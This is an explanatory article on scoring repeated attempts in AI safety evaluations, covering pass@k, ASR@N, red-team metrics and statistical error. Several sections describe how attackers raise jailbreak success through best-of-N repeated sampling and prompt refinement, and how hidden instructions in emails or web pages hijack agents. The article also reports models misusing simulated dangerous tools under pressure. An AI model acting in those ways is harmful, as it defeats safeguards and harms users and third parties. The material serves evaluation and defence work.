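# Which run counts when AI safety evaluations allow many attempts

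## Attempts, settings and the number that gets reported

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous ability, whether it tends to misbehave, or if people can get past its safeguards. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. The results help determine whether a model is released, to whom, and with which restrictions.

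Most of these tests give a model a list of tasks and score it as a percentage. A model can take the same test hundreds of times. Language models generate text partly by chance, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. Testers can also change the instructions, the tools or the amount of computing they allow. Each combination of attempt and settings produces its own percentage, and someone has to choose which one to publish. Testers and developers have no general agreement on which one that should be, or on whether they may choose it after seeing the results.

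### What the tests try to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as how much closer the model brings a particular actor, such as a novice or a criminal group, to a particular harm. Letting a novice try to make a pathogen would be unsafe, so testers use proxy tasks instead. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify*. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design a proxy task for each, try to get the model to do it, and take some action, such as holding back the release, if the model succeeds. If the model fails, they proceed as though it were safe. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this conclusion is justified only if the harm requires the proxy skill and the testers drew out what the model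 can do.

Success on a proxy task can also mislead. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a 153-person laboratory trial in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the work.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, describes capabilities as "the tasks it can complete" and propensities as "the behaviors it may exhibit in completing those tasks". *PropensityBench* (2025) tests propensity by giving a model simulated dangerous tools and recording whether the model uses them under pressure. Models frequently did, including models that could not have carried out the same actions unaided.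 Capability can also be dangerous without a harmful propensity, since a capable and perfectly obedient model may help a malicious user.

In a red-teaming exercise, people or programs play the attacker and try to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. One harmful answer proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a week without one is only weak evidence that they can't be, because a real attacker may have more time or a better idea.

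Capability tests are lopsided in the same way. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to show one, so METR had to rely on past trends and information from Anthropic.

### Items, attempts, runs and settings

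An *item* is one task or question in an evaluation. An *attempt* is one try by the model at one item or, in red-teaming, one try by an attacker at one harmful goal. A *run* is one pass of a model through a whole evaluation under one *setting*. The setting is everything testers hold fixed during the run: model version, prompt, tools, budget, safeguards and scoring rule.

Terminology varies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, calls an attempt a "trial" and a whole batch of evaluations a "testing run" in *Best Practice*, its guide for outside testers. The guide also warns that testers can't remove chance altogether by turning down the "temperature", the control on how much randomness enters the output. Answers still vary at zero, partly because of how the company serving the model batches requests together.

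A *scaffold* is the software that gives a model tools and lets it act in a loop, so it can type a command, read the output and try something else. A *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt. Such settings can differ a good deal between versions of the same test. In one version of a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave its models two hours of tool use and a million tokens. In a second version, it allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied eight graded reports from earlier attempts.

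A model also comes in versions. A *snapshot* is a version saved at some point during training. A *helpful-only model* is a version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers use it because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. If anyone can download a model's weights, attackers can remove the refusals themselves, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for tests on versions deliberately retrained to be harmful.

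Readers usually learn these details from a *system card*, the report a developer publishes on a model's testing and safeguards when it releases the model, and they have to read it closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released under two names, one with stricter safeguards than the other. Several of the model's biology scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals lowered the results. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's summary two pages earlier, which states that all the evaluations in the section were run on the final snapshot. Outside testers also have to deal with changing snapshots. METR (2026) published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, but they date from 23 September and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early".

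Safeguards and scoring software also affect results. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on one test of long projects and handed them to an older model midway. The evaluators compared two sets of results, one for the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and one that included the mixed work. When Anthropic updated its version of a virology quiz, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, and it may well be right, but the update would have changed which model a headline named as better at virology.

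### How a score feeds a decision

A *threshold* is a level, set in advance, at which a result calls for some action, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Thresholds make small differences matter. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The coding model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored 23.8% on a virology test, give or take 6.2 points. Human experts average 22% on that test, so the margin of error is too wide to tell whether the model matches them.

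Developers seldom base a decision on one number. Anthropic defines its formal threshold for the more serious biological risk in words (could the model stand in for scarce, world-class expertise?) and treats test scores as evidence towards a judgement. This helps keep a poor test from forcing a bad decision, but it also leaves room to discount a score after seeing it. On a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test no longer separates strong models and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but they would have been just as sensible before anyone saw the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's following system card, agrees with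 the company's call on biology but asks what higher score would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the model fell short of the threshold or the threshold moved.

### Three meanings of "best of n"

Much confusion about repeated attempts comes from the phrase "best of n", which can describe a product, a metric or a reporting habit. The three differ in what information is available when choosing among the attempts.

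A product can generate n answers and submit only one. For example, a coding assistant might write ten versions of a repair, run the available checks on each and submit the most promising, without being told which are correct. If it chooses badly, the user gets a bad answer, and the score should reflect that.

The metric usually called pass@k credits an item if any of k attempts succeeds. The grader has the answer key, so nobody has to pick out the good answer from the bad ones, and the score can be far higher than any real product would achieve.

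As a reporting habit, best-of-n means completing n runs and choosing which one to publish after seeing the scores. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need lasting access to the same model, partly because developers could then no longer cherry-pick high-scoring runs.

In the RNA test, Anthropic set two bars for the model's average score. The lower bar was the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, and the higher was the best participant's score. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. On predicting how well given sequences would work, its average cleared only the lower bar, but one of the eight attempts beat the best participant. If Anthropic had counted the best attempt instead of the average, the model would have cleared both bars.

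### One set of logs, many scores

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests one model on 40 cyber tasks, each of which requires it to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Prompt A states only the task, prompt B adds a general method of working, and prompt C adds detailed advice from a professional security tester. The model gets ten attempts at each task under each prompt, which makes 1,200 attempts, or thirty runs through the full set. Company policy requires extra safeguards at a score of 50% but does not define "score".

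| Successes in ten attempts | Tasks, prompt A | Tasks, prompt B | Tasks, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 | 18 | 12 | 5 |
| **Successful attempts out of 400** | **126** | **166** | **218** |

From these logs the developer could publish any of the following.

| Headline score | Calculation | Result | Against the 50% line |
|---|---|---|---|
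| Average single attempt, prompt A | 126 of 400 | 31.5% | below |
| Tasks solved in all ten attempts, prompt C | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | below |
| Average single attempt, all prompts | 510 of 1,200 | 42.5% | below |
| Average single attempt, prompt C | 218 of 400 | 54.5% | above |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten, prompt A | 22 of 40 | 55% | above |
| Highest of the thirty runs (under prompt C) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | above |
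| Tasks solved at least once in ten, prompt C | 35 of 40 | 87.5% | above |

Most of these figures can be defended. The 31.5% estimates what a curious amateur would get from one try. The 54.5% does the same for someone with relevant expertise, which a serious attacker would presumably acquire or hire. If failed break-ins have no consequences, an attacker needs only one success per target, which is a reason to use 87.5%. If a single failure sets off an alarm, reliability matters more, and 37.5% may be relevant. The seemingly neutral average over all prompts describes no actual person, unless attackers happen to split evenly among the three.

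The 62.5% comes from the same prompt as the 54.5%. The extra eight points are due to luck in the best run, so reporting that run introduces selection bias and overestimates what the model does in one pass.

Changing the scoring rule matters about as much as changing the prompt. The bare prompt scores 55% with ten attempts, and the expert prompt scores 54.5% with one. "Best of n" can also describe a product that makes several attempts and submits one. A system that made ten attempts under prompt C and submitted one at random would score 54.5% on average, while one that could always recognise the right string would score 87.5%.

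The logs are not enough to determine which of these scores is right, because the scores apply to different attackers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers in its guide to choose how to combine attempts based on what they set out to measure. If the developer had preregistered its choice by writing "average single attempt, prompt C" into a dated plan before the first attempt, there would have been one answer under the policy.

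### Who gains from which error

A developer gains from high scores on product benchmarks, the tests that customers use to compare models. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, and labels the figure a high-effort result. This is fair disclosure, but a customer who pays for less effort should still expect a lower score. With any such number, it is natural to suspect that the developer tried harder than a customer would.

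On a danger test, a low score is more suspect than a high one, because it spares the developer delay, extra safeguards and awkward questions. The worry is that the testers did not try as hard as an attacker would. Charnock and colleagues call a dangerous ability that goes undetected through too little effort a false negative, and an overestimate of the danger a false positive. A false positive harms the developer and its legitimate users through lost sales and blocked requests, while much of the harm from a false negative falls on people who never agreed to the test.

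Publishing the best of thirty runs in a system card therefore makes a product look better than it usually is, but on a danger test it errs on the side of caution. Publishing a single run with a bare prompt and the safeguards on would be a modest way to advertise a product, but on a danger test it may hide the danger the test was meant to detect.

Evaluators can understate a model's dangerous capabilities without being dishonest. Engineers look for a bug when a model does badly on a product benchmark, but a low score on a danger test is welcome, so a broken tool or misread instruction that caused it is more likely to go unfixed.

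Cybersecurity is the obvious exception to the rule. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and it uses Mythos 5.1 to power a product that scans customers' code for weaknesses. A high cyber score is therefore both a warning and a selling point. Outside testers also have their own interests. A red team has reason to count generously if its fee or reputation depends on finding holes, and evaluators who rely on a developer for early access may have reason to be tactful. METR discloses that it assessed Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

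## Scoring repeated attempts at the same task

Testers who attempt every task ten times have to turn the ten results per task into one score. The simplest way is to calculate the share of attempts that succeed on each task, then average over tasks. This estimates *pass@1*, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. One attempt per task also estimates pass@1, but less precisely.

*Pass@k* counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, while *all-k success* counts it only if all k succeed. In a *majority vote*, the system returns its most common answer, and the item counts as solved if that answer is right. Voting only works when answers can match exactly, as numbers or multiple-choice letters do, so it is poorly suited to tasks like writing laboratory protocols, which will rarely match word for word across attempts.

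Papers usually write success on all k attempts as "pass^k", which is easy to misread as "pass@k". The notation comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents. In customer service, a good answer to one customer doesn't make up for a bad answer to the next.

### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k comes from research on writing code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, trace it to 2019 work by Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. This gives a noisy score, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead generated more attempts than they needed (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100), counted the successes, and calculated for each problem

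pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of attempts, c is the number of successes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the log are all failures. The benchmark's score is the average over problems.

Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts and the tester wants pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, 126 leave out the success, so the estimate is 0.5. A simpler method uses the observed success rate of 0.1 to compute 1 − 0.9⁵, which gives 0.41, but Chen and colleagues warn that this method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average, so a test for dangerous capabilities would tend to understate the danger.

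All-k success has a matching formula, C(c, k) / C(n, k), and a matching shortcut that gives too high a result. With five successes in ten attempts, the formula gives 0.4% for all-5 success, while the shortcut gives 3.1%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives both formulas on the condition that earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones. If the third attempt at a hacking task leaves a back door open on the practice computer, the fourth doesn't start from the same environment.

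Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, treats crashes and other system errors as failed attempts. This strictness is appropriate for testing a product, but in a test of whether a model is dangerous, the same rule lowers the score for errors that an attacker could get past by trying again.

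The formula can't produce a pass@100 from ten attempts. To estimate it, testers need a statistical model of how success rates vary across tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits one such model, and its estimates from five attempts per task closely follow results from 80. This could save a lot of money on long agent tasks. But if the AI fails a task five times, it might be unable to do the task or might succeed one time in fifty, and testers have to use results from other tasks to guess which.

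### Two models with the same average

One model might always solve the same 20% of tasks and never solve the rest, while another might solve each task on 20% of attempts.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over attempts (pass@1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Solved at least once in ten (pass@10) | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Solved all ten times (all-10 success) | 0.20 | 0.0000001 |
| Majority vote, many attempts | 0.20 | depends on the wrong answers |

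Model B fails all ten attempts at a task with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so its pass@10 is about 0.89. The probability that all ten attempts succeed is about one in ten million. If its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will win a vote on every task given enough attempts, but if it gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, that answer will win nearly every vote.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when every task is equally hard for the model. Model B is at that extreme and Model A is at the opposite one, so a model with a pass@1 of 0.20 can have a pass@10 anywhere between 0.20 and 0.89. In the hypothetical cyber test described earlier, the model averaged 54.5% under the expert prompt. If all 40 tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved practically all of them within ten attempts.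 It actually solved 87.5%, because it failed every attempt at five tasks. If a developer publishes the number of successes on each task, readers can calculate any of these scores.

Real models fall between the two. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with randomness turned down wherever the provider allowed it. They measured consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task. A model that always gets the same result on a given task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Model A would score 1 and Model B 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, which often failed on a repeat of a task they had already solved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger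 ones.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers point out that a developer can work around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that occur on different tasks from run to run. Similarly, someone defending against misuse can tell which attacks are beyond Model A, because its failures are consistent, but can't safely ignore any attack on the list with Model B, because its failures vary.

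### When one success is enough

The mean suits one-shot use, where a person asks once and acts on the answer. All-k success suits a model that works unattended. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without a human checking its work. All-k success also suits safeguards, which have to hold every time. An attacker's chance of getting through at least once is one minus the safeguard's all-k success. Red-teamers report this chance as the attack success rate at N.

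Pass@k suits an attacker who can keep trying after a failure and can tell when an attempt has worked. The second condition is easy to miss because a benchmark's grader has the answer key and so always meets it. Chen and colleagues call a selector that has the answer key an "oracle". One version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with a single program each, and 77.5% when the oracle chose from 100 programs per problem. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on having the answer key.

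Extra attempts don't close the gap between producing a right answer and selecting it. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), going from 100 to 10,000 attempts at each maths problem raised pass@k from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from voting or from a second model that rated the answers rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because extra attempts only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. In one set of 500 maths problems with 256 attempts at each, the right answer appeared at least once for 88% of problems but was the most common answer for only 45%. The vote had almost stopped improving by 64 attempts. With any model, if the most common answer to a problem is wrong, more attempts make the vote less likely to be right. The models tested were small and are now old, and the gap may be narrower for current ones.

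An automatic checker helps only as far as it is accurate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that wrong programs sometimes pass their tests, so a user who relies on the tests will accept those programs.

Pass@k also rewards guessing. A model that picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten attempts. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) points out that pass@k counts a lucky guess the same as sound reasoning. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on training methods, stops at k = 32 partly for this reason.

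### A protocol the user can't check

Pass@k is hard to apply to biology because a novice may not be able to tell which answers work. Suppose a novice asks a model for a laboratory protocol ten times, and each answer has an independent 20% chance of working. Pass@10 is 0.89, but a novice who can't tell the ten protocols apart and picks one at random has only a 20% chance of success. With the time and materials to try three, the chance is 49%. The relevant k is therefore the number of answers the user can test, which may be very small in a laboratory, rather than the practically unlimited number the model can write. If all ten protocols contain the same mistake, testing more of them does not improve the chance of success.

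The evidence suggests that novices are poor judges of such answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices access to several leading models and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Most novices (83.1%) tried to verify the models' answers, but when novices reported being 100% confident, they averaged only about 45%. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 0.49 and novices using models scored 0.25, so even pass@1 overestimated what these users could achieve. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, on which novices scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21, so going back and forth with several models can apparently beat asking one model once.

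The laboratory trial mentioned earlier, in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completion rates, also casts doubt on pass@k. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that participants who used the models more did not do better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a novice can simply keep asking until something works.

There is still a case for reporting pass@k in biology as an upper bound. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) notes that no method of choosing among k answers can succeed more often than pass@k. A low pass@10 is therefore reassuring for any user who gets no more than ten answers. A high one is harder to interpret. An expert might recognise the good protocol at a glance, and a well-funded team could try all ten, so 0.89 may be about right for them, but it is far too high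 for the novice. The bound also applies only to choosing among separate answers, so a user who reports what went wrong and asks for a correction may exceed it.

### Meta's reasons for using two metrics

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's assessment of its coding model, uses pass@10 for hacking challenges and averages with 95% confidence intervals for chemistry, biology and propensity. Meta argues that pass@10 suits hacking challenges because each one ends in success or failure, often has several solutions, and resembles real attacks, in which "attackers have multiple opportunities". Meta also says that pass@10 is established practice in cybersecurity research. It gives no separate argument for using averages in the other areas.

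Those reasons apply to both fields. A multiple-choice biology answer is also either right or wrong, there is often more than one way to do an experiment, and a would-be poisoner can also ask ten times. The better reason, which Meta doesn't give, is that a hacker knows when a break-in has worked. Meta's choice of metrics is still sound, particularly because pass@10 on multiple-choice questions would mostly reward guessing.

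In propensity evaluations, the average shows how often a model misbehaves but is less informative about whether it will ever misbehave. A model that lies once in 10,000 conversations has an excellent average, but with enough users it will lie every day.

Meta made ten attempts at each hacking challenge, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. When n and k are both ten, the formula for pass@k gives 1 for a challenge if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, which is the noisy method that Chen and colleagues set out to avoid. The model solved 10 of 40 challenges on one benchmark, and the three models Meta compared it with solved between 7 and 11. Meta gives margins of error for its biology scores but not for its hacking scores. On a set of 12 harder challenges, one lucky success raises the score by more than eight percentage points.

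### More attempts are not more questions

A benchmark score depends partly on the model's luck on each question and partly on which questions happened to be in the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, and shows that the total variance is the sum of the two. Making more attempts at the same questions reduces only the prediction noise.

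Suppose a tester draws 40 tasks at random from a large pool and has Models A and B attempt each task once. For both models the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 6.3 percentage points. Ten attempts per task would cut it to 2 points for Model B but leave it at 6.3 for Model A, because Model A's other nine attempts at each task only repeat the first result. Using the same 400 attempts on 400 different tasks would cut it to 2 points for both.

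Real benchmarks can closely resemble Model A. Bay and Yearick analysed logs with 10,000 attempts at each maths problem and found that these estimated the average about as precisely as one attempt each at twice as many problems. New tasks are expensive to write, and pass@10 requires repeated attempts, but a tester who has the choice should usually add tasks rather than attempts when estimating the mean.

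How much the choice of questions matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as AI 800-3 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on a fixed set of questions) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on all questions similar to those in the set). If Model A solves 8 of the 40 tasks, one run is enough to establish that its benchmark accuracy is exactly 20%, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points.

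Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks. In its summary, *New Report*, NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common formula for a margin of error, which divides the spread of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide margins for benchmark accuracy. NIST also shows that a more elaborate statistical model, which estimates each question's difficulty, can narrow the margins further but requires extra assumptions. The statistical model can also distinguish between benchmarks with similar average scores. The AI models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but on the table problems they were more consistent on each question, and the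 differences between questions were larger.

Safety testers nearly always need generalized accuracy, because they care about hacking rather than 40 particular puzzles. Wang allows for exceptions where the specific questions matter, such as a driving test with a published list of questions. Another might be a company testing whether a model can break into the company's ten servers. Generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and no margin of error accounts for whether real attacks resemble them.

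Repeated attempts can do much more to show that a new model outperforms the last one on the same questions than to show that it has crossed a fixed threshold. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the luck in choosing the questions cancels out. On the 164 coding problems from the Codex paper, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many attempts reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

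Meta's margins of error on its biology tests account for luck in both the choice of questions and the attempts at them. Meta repeatedly draws a random sample of the questions, then a random sample of the attempts at each, and measures how much the average score varies. The virology test on which the model scored 23.8% had 101 questions, with at least seven attempts at each. Treating those attempts as some 700 separate questions would have given a margin of about 3 points, about half the 6.2 that Meta reports.

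Questions may not be independent of one another either. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a model on sets of 100 maths problems generated from templates. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from one set to the next when every problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when each set used ten templates with ten variants each. On the ten-template sets, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score only about half the time. A correction estimated from earlier results largely fixed the intervals for pass@1, but for pass@16 the corrected 95% intervals contained the right score only 76% of the time on those sets. Meta's 12 harder hacking challenges are also templates that can each generate many variants, so running more variants would make the test longer but it would still be built on 12 ideas.

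## Counting attempts in red-teaming

Red-teamers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this normally means the share of harmful *goals* an attacker achieves, even though the name suggests the share of attacks that work. A goal might be getting a model to help build a phishing website, and an attacker may get one attempt at each goal or several hundred. The *attack success rate at N*, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful goals an attacker achieves at least once in N attempts. It is mathematically the same as pass@k and can likewise overstate the danger from attackers who can't tell which attempts worked.

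An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that compared two *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. One scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first was tried 392 times on each goal and the second only once. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so we can't tell from these scores which jailbreak is better.

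Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave a small Llama 2 model 160 requests 50 times each, unchanged and with the sampling randomness set high, it complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, and many scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, and some of the "harmful" requests were harmless (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps). Still, anyone who reports ASR@50 for a new jailbreak should also report the success rate from repeating the plain request 50 times.

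*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) found that success rates against leading models of the time kept rising with the number of attempts, up to 10,000 per goal.

Repetition also works against agents, which are models that act through tools. In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had had the same 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The rate was only 80%, which implies that some attacks almost never worked, even when repeated.

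### What counts as one attempt

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts every reply that the target model generates. Every attack has to query its target, outsiders can count the queries, and companies limit how many a user may send. Some attacks also use a second model to write or improve the prompts, and the paper counts calls to that model separately.

An attempt can also be a whole conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attackers that respond to the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. If each conversation lasts 30 turns, ten attempts counted by conversation are 300 counted by turn.

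For human attackers, working time may be a better measure than the number of attempts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that the team needs about five hours to jailbreak a model for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harms. These are times for specialists, and a novice might need far longer or never succeed.

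A developer might also pay a red team to attack a model for two weeks. If the question is whether such a team can break the model's safeguards, the whole campaign counts as one attempt, even if the team sends thousands of messages. The team can find a vulnerability, but a single campaign can't establish how often similar campaigns would find one.

OpenAI's card scores the model as a defender, using a *worst-case defender success rate*. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if none of the n attacks gets unsafe help from it. This rate equals one minus ASR@n and is all-k success applied to a safeguard. "Worst case" means the worst of n attempts by the attackers OpenAI used, and someone else may have a better attack. OpenAI runs the test without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the result describes the model alone.

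The card also gives a defender rate for another kind of attack, averaged over single queries, which readers could easily confuse with the worst-case rate. A model that averages 99% on every goal has a worst-case rate of only 37% over 100 independent attacks.

### Predicting ASR@N from fewer attempts

Making a thousand attempts at every goal is expensive. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method that predicts the result from a smaller test.

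SABER assumes that each harmful goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, θ. The goal survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Across goals, θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean of the distribution is a/(a + b), which is also ASR@1. Averaging the survival probability over all goals gives

ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N)] / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N)]

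where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When N is large, this is close to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] N^(−a)

The parameter a controls how quickly the share of unbroken goals shrinks. If a is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve that share.

Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 4.5, so the average chance per attempt is 10%. The table compares this with a model on which every goal has exactly a 10% chance.

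| Attempts per goal | Chances vary (a = 0.5, b = 4.5) | Every goal at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 100 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 93% | nearly 100% |

The first column of results rises more slowly because about 23% of the goals have less than a 1% chance of success per attempt. The short formula is accurate for 100 attempts but gives only 35% for ten, so the exact formula is necessary when N is small.

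To test SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, for 12 combinations of attack, target model and grader. They then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. Their main version starts from the measured ASR@100 and uses only the parameter a from the fitted distribution. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

The pass@k shortcut described earlier, which plugs in the observed success rates and tends to underestimate, was off by 12.04 points. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, the shortcut predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%. SABER's remaining errors also tend to be underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

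The Beta distribution passed statistical checks in nine of the 12 cases. In the others, the results were borderline or unusually many requests had a chance of success near zero or one. The basic model also implies that an attacker will eventually achieve every goal. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which some goals are never achieved, but as with capability tests, a run of failures can't show which ones. The two target models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, were far from the frontier, partly because testing the most expensive models would have cost too much.

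SABER also suggests how to divide a fixed number of attempts among goals. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of *a* was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. As with capability tests, adding goals is often more useful than adding attempts at the same goals.

### Attacks that swap places

An attack that beats another with a few attempts can do worse with many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that a model trained to write jailbreaks beat a simple repeated-sampling attack on the first attempt. By the fifteenth, repeated sampling was ahead, and after 1,000 attempts it had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. The fitted distributions suggest that the trained attacker's chance of success per attempt was near zero or near one for many goals, so it achieved them almost immediately or hardly ever. More goals had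 a small chance of success under repeated sampling, which added up over many attempts.

He et al. found a similar reversal on Llama-3.1-8B. After five calls to the target, an attack that uses a second model to refine its prompts had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for repeated sampling. After 100 calls, the refinement attack had reached 91.5% and repeated sampling 96.0%.

In both cases, a red team that chose its strongest attack from single attempts would have picked the wrong one for an attacker who can try many times. The same mathematics applies to defences, so the safety ranking of two models could also reverse as the number of attempts, N, grows. A developer could then truthfully call either model safer by choosing which N to report.

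### Grading errors add up

Red-teamers usually use an automatic grader, often another language model, to decide whether an attempt succeeded. ASR@N counts a goal as achieved if the grader marks any of the N answers as harmful, so every extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. If the grader wrongly marks a share f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N harmless answers is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

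In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that if f is 1%, a grader would mark about 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. After 100 attempts, it would mark 63%. In the table above, a true ASR@100 of 80% would be measured as about 93%.

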